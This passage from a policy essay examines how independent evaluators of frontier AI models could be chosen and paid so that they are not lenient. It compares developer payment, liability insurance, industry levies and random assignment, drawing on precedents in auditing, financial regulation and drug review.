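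The administrator would pay when an evaluator reached agreed milestones and had followed its plan, without seeing the findings. This is a clever rule, since an administrator who doesn't know the result can't reward or punish it. It would also stop the administrator from noticing a worthless report, so the body that licenses evaluators would need to check their work. The proposal's publication rules are less convincing. Regulators would receive full findings, while the public would get anonymous, combined results and a short statement of assurance. With only a handful of frontier developers, combined results would either reveal who did what or provide very little information.

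*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects to the main American bills on evaluators because developers would typically still choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This is true of the federal FRONTIER bill, so a government licence wouldn't remove an evaluator's incentive to be lenient. The essay proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

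Suppose an insurer covers a developer for losses of up to $500 million, and a lenient evaluator puts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss at 1% when it is 3%. The insurer would set its premium to cover expected claims of $5 million a year, but claims would average $15 million, so it would gladly pay $1 million for an accurate evaluation. But if a disaster cost $50 billion, the insurer would still pay only $500 million, so it would have no more reason to prevent that disaster than one a hundredth of the size. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes, which are the main reason for evaluating frontier models. An insurer also has little reason to publish what it learns.

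Brundage and colleagues want independence rules that could apply whoever pays. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable evaluator, and people moving between developers and evaluators would face waiting periods. The paper lists insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies as possible payers, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how they perform. That caution is fair about AI, but the Gujarat result seems strong enough to justify a trial of random assignment, which would also produce some of the missing evidence.

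### Company audits and skilled-person reviews

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the usual precedent for a levy. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Listed companies and brokers must pay it a fee, which for companies depends on their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

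Under the PCAOB system, companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the levy pays for inspectors who check the auditors' work. In 2023 those inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately look at riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspection seems to make auditors stricter. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls.

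Britain's skilled-person reviews give the regulator more control over a single case. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, and it sets the scope. It can appoint the expert itself or approve one the firm chooses, and the firm pays either way. An AI regulator could use the same power after a serious incident. This approach costs taxpayers little and needs no permanent fund, but it works only if the regulator knows enough to order the review and define its questions.

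Skilled-person reports are normally confidential, which has caused trouble. After complaints about how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, the authority commissioned a review and received it in 2016. The authority published only a summary, so a parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
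|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | Largely METR, within the access it has | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| American company audit | The company | The company | Law and auditing standards | The law, which makes the opinion public |
| Skilled-person review | The regulator, or the firm with approval | The firm | The regulator | The regulator |
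| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Developers, voluntarily | Methods approved by the fund | Not specified |
| Kalkar and colleagues' levy | The fund's administrator | Developers, by law | A plan approved in advance | Full report to regulators, summary to the public |

A government could combine the best parts of these approaches. A lottery would choose among qualified evaluators, and developers would pay through a levy. The regulator would set a minimum scope that evaluators could extend, and evaluators would publish their findings after a short period for redactions. If a legislature will accept only one of these measures, random selection is the one to adopt first, because it needs no new tax and removes the developer's main way of rewarding leniency.

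### What a levy would raise

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier developers have combined revenue of $100 billion a year. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million. If developers passed all of it on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would cost two cents more.

Kalkar and colleagues divide their fund into five accounts but don't say how much should go to each. One possible split is:

| Account | Amount |
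|---|---|
| Evaluations | $60m |
| Reserve for repeat tests and incidents | $15m |
| Shared methods and new evaluators | $15m |
| Administration and oversight | $7m |
| Public reporting | $3m |

At $300,000 per evaluator per year, the $60 million would pay for 200 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier evaluation. A new fund couldn't hire 200 good evaluators in its first year, and would mostly bid up the salaries of existing ones. In the earlier example, two assessments for each of ten developers required 36 evaluators and cost about $11 million. A levy of 0.02% would raise $20 million, which would cover those assessments and leave $9 million for back-checks and shared methods. A law could set the levy at 0.02% at first and allow it to rise to 0.1% as the number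 of evaluators grows.

How much a developer pays also depends on whether the levy applies to revenue or capital spending. A developer with $2 billion in revenue that spends $40 billion on data centres would pay $2 million under a 0.1% revenue levy, but $20 million under Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% levy on capital spending. Capital spending is a better guide to who is building the most powerful models, but a developer that rents its computing power has little of it. Revenue is easier to check, so it is probably the better starting point, with a minimum payment for any developer whose models are large enough.

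A developer's bill shouldn't depend on how many evaluations it undergoes in a year, because it would then save money by resisting another one. The fund also needs a reserve large enough to cover a year with a large revenue shortfall. If one company supplied 60% of the fund's $100 million in revenue and refused to pay while it fought the levy in court, the fund would lose $60 million.

Companies can gain influence over a regulator even when the levy they pay is compulsory. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines since 1992. In return for the fees, the Food and Drug Administration accepts deadlines for its decisions. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after officials negotiate the terms with the industry. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than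 drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later. An AI levy should be permanent, and the law that creates it shouldn't promise developers a quick result.

### When the government is the paymaster

An evaluator that relies on public contracts may be too lenient towards the government, and a public fund that both selects and pays evaluators would increase that risk. If the fund provided all of an evaluator's income, it could close the evaluator by withdrawing its funding. A government might also want its own country's developers to look safe.

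In December 1994, a US federal health research agency published advice on back pain, saying there was little evidence for some common kinds of surgery. Back surgeons lobbied against the agency, and some members of Congress tried to abolish it. It survived, but lost about a fifth of its budget and stopped writing such advice. The agency had other political enemies at the time, but other public bodies could easily have concluded that publishing unwelcome findings would put their funding at risk.

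A levy gives only partial protection. Companies fund the PCAOB rather than taxpayers, yet in 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate dropped that provision for procedural reasons. The board's 2026 budget was still about 9% lower than the year before, because the commission can cut what the board spends.

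Evaluators in the United States already have reason to worry about political interference. CNBC reported that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Some of his former advisers have criticized METR. If the president could dismiss a fund's managers, the fund might quietly stop assigning work to METR, and it would be hard to prove why.

This danger doesn't make developer-pays the better choice, because developers have a direct financial interest in nearly every finding, while a government has one only in some. But a legislature should design the fund with the danger in mind. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts and budget restrictions. Managers with fixed, overlapping terms and a levy rate written into law would help. Published rules for the lottery would let outsiders check whether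 an evaluator had lost by chance.

Mixed funding gives further protection. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps both away from the committees that judge the research. After industry attacked a study linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute published a reanalysis in 2000 that largely confirmed the original result. The reanalysis was harder to dismiss because industry had helped pay for it.

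An evaluator could likewise take assignments from the fund while donors or foreign government contracts continued to cover perhaps a third of its costs. If the fund cancelled an assignment halfway through, that money would be enough to finish and publish the report, provided the law also let the evaluator keep its access to the model until the work was done.
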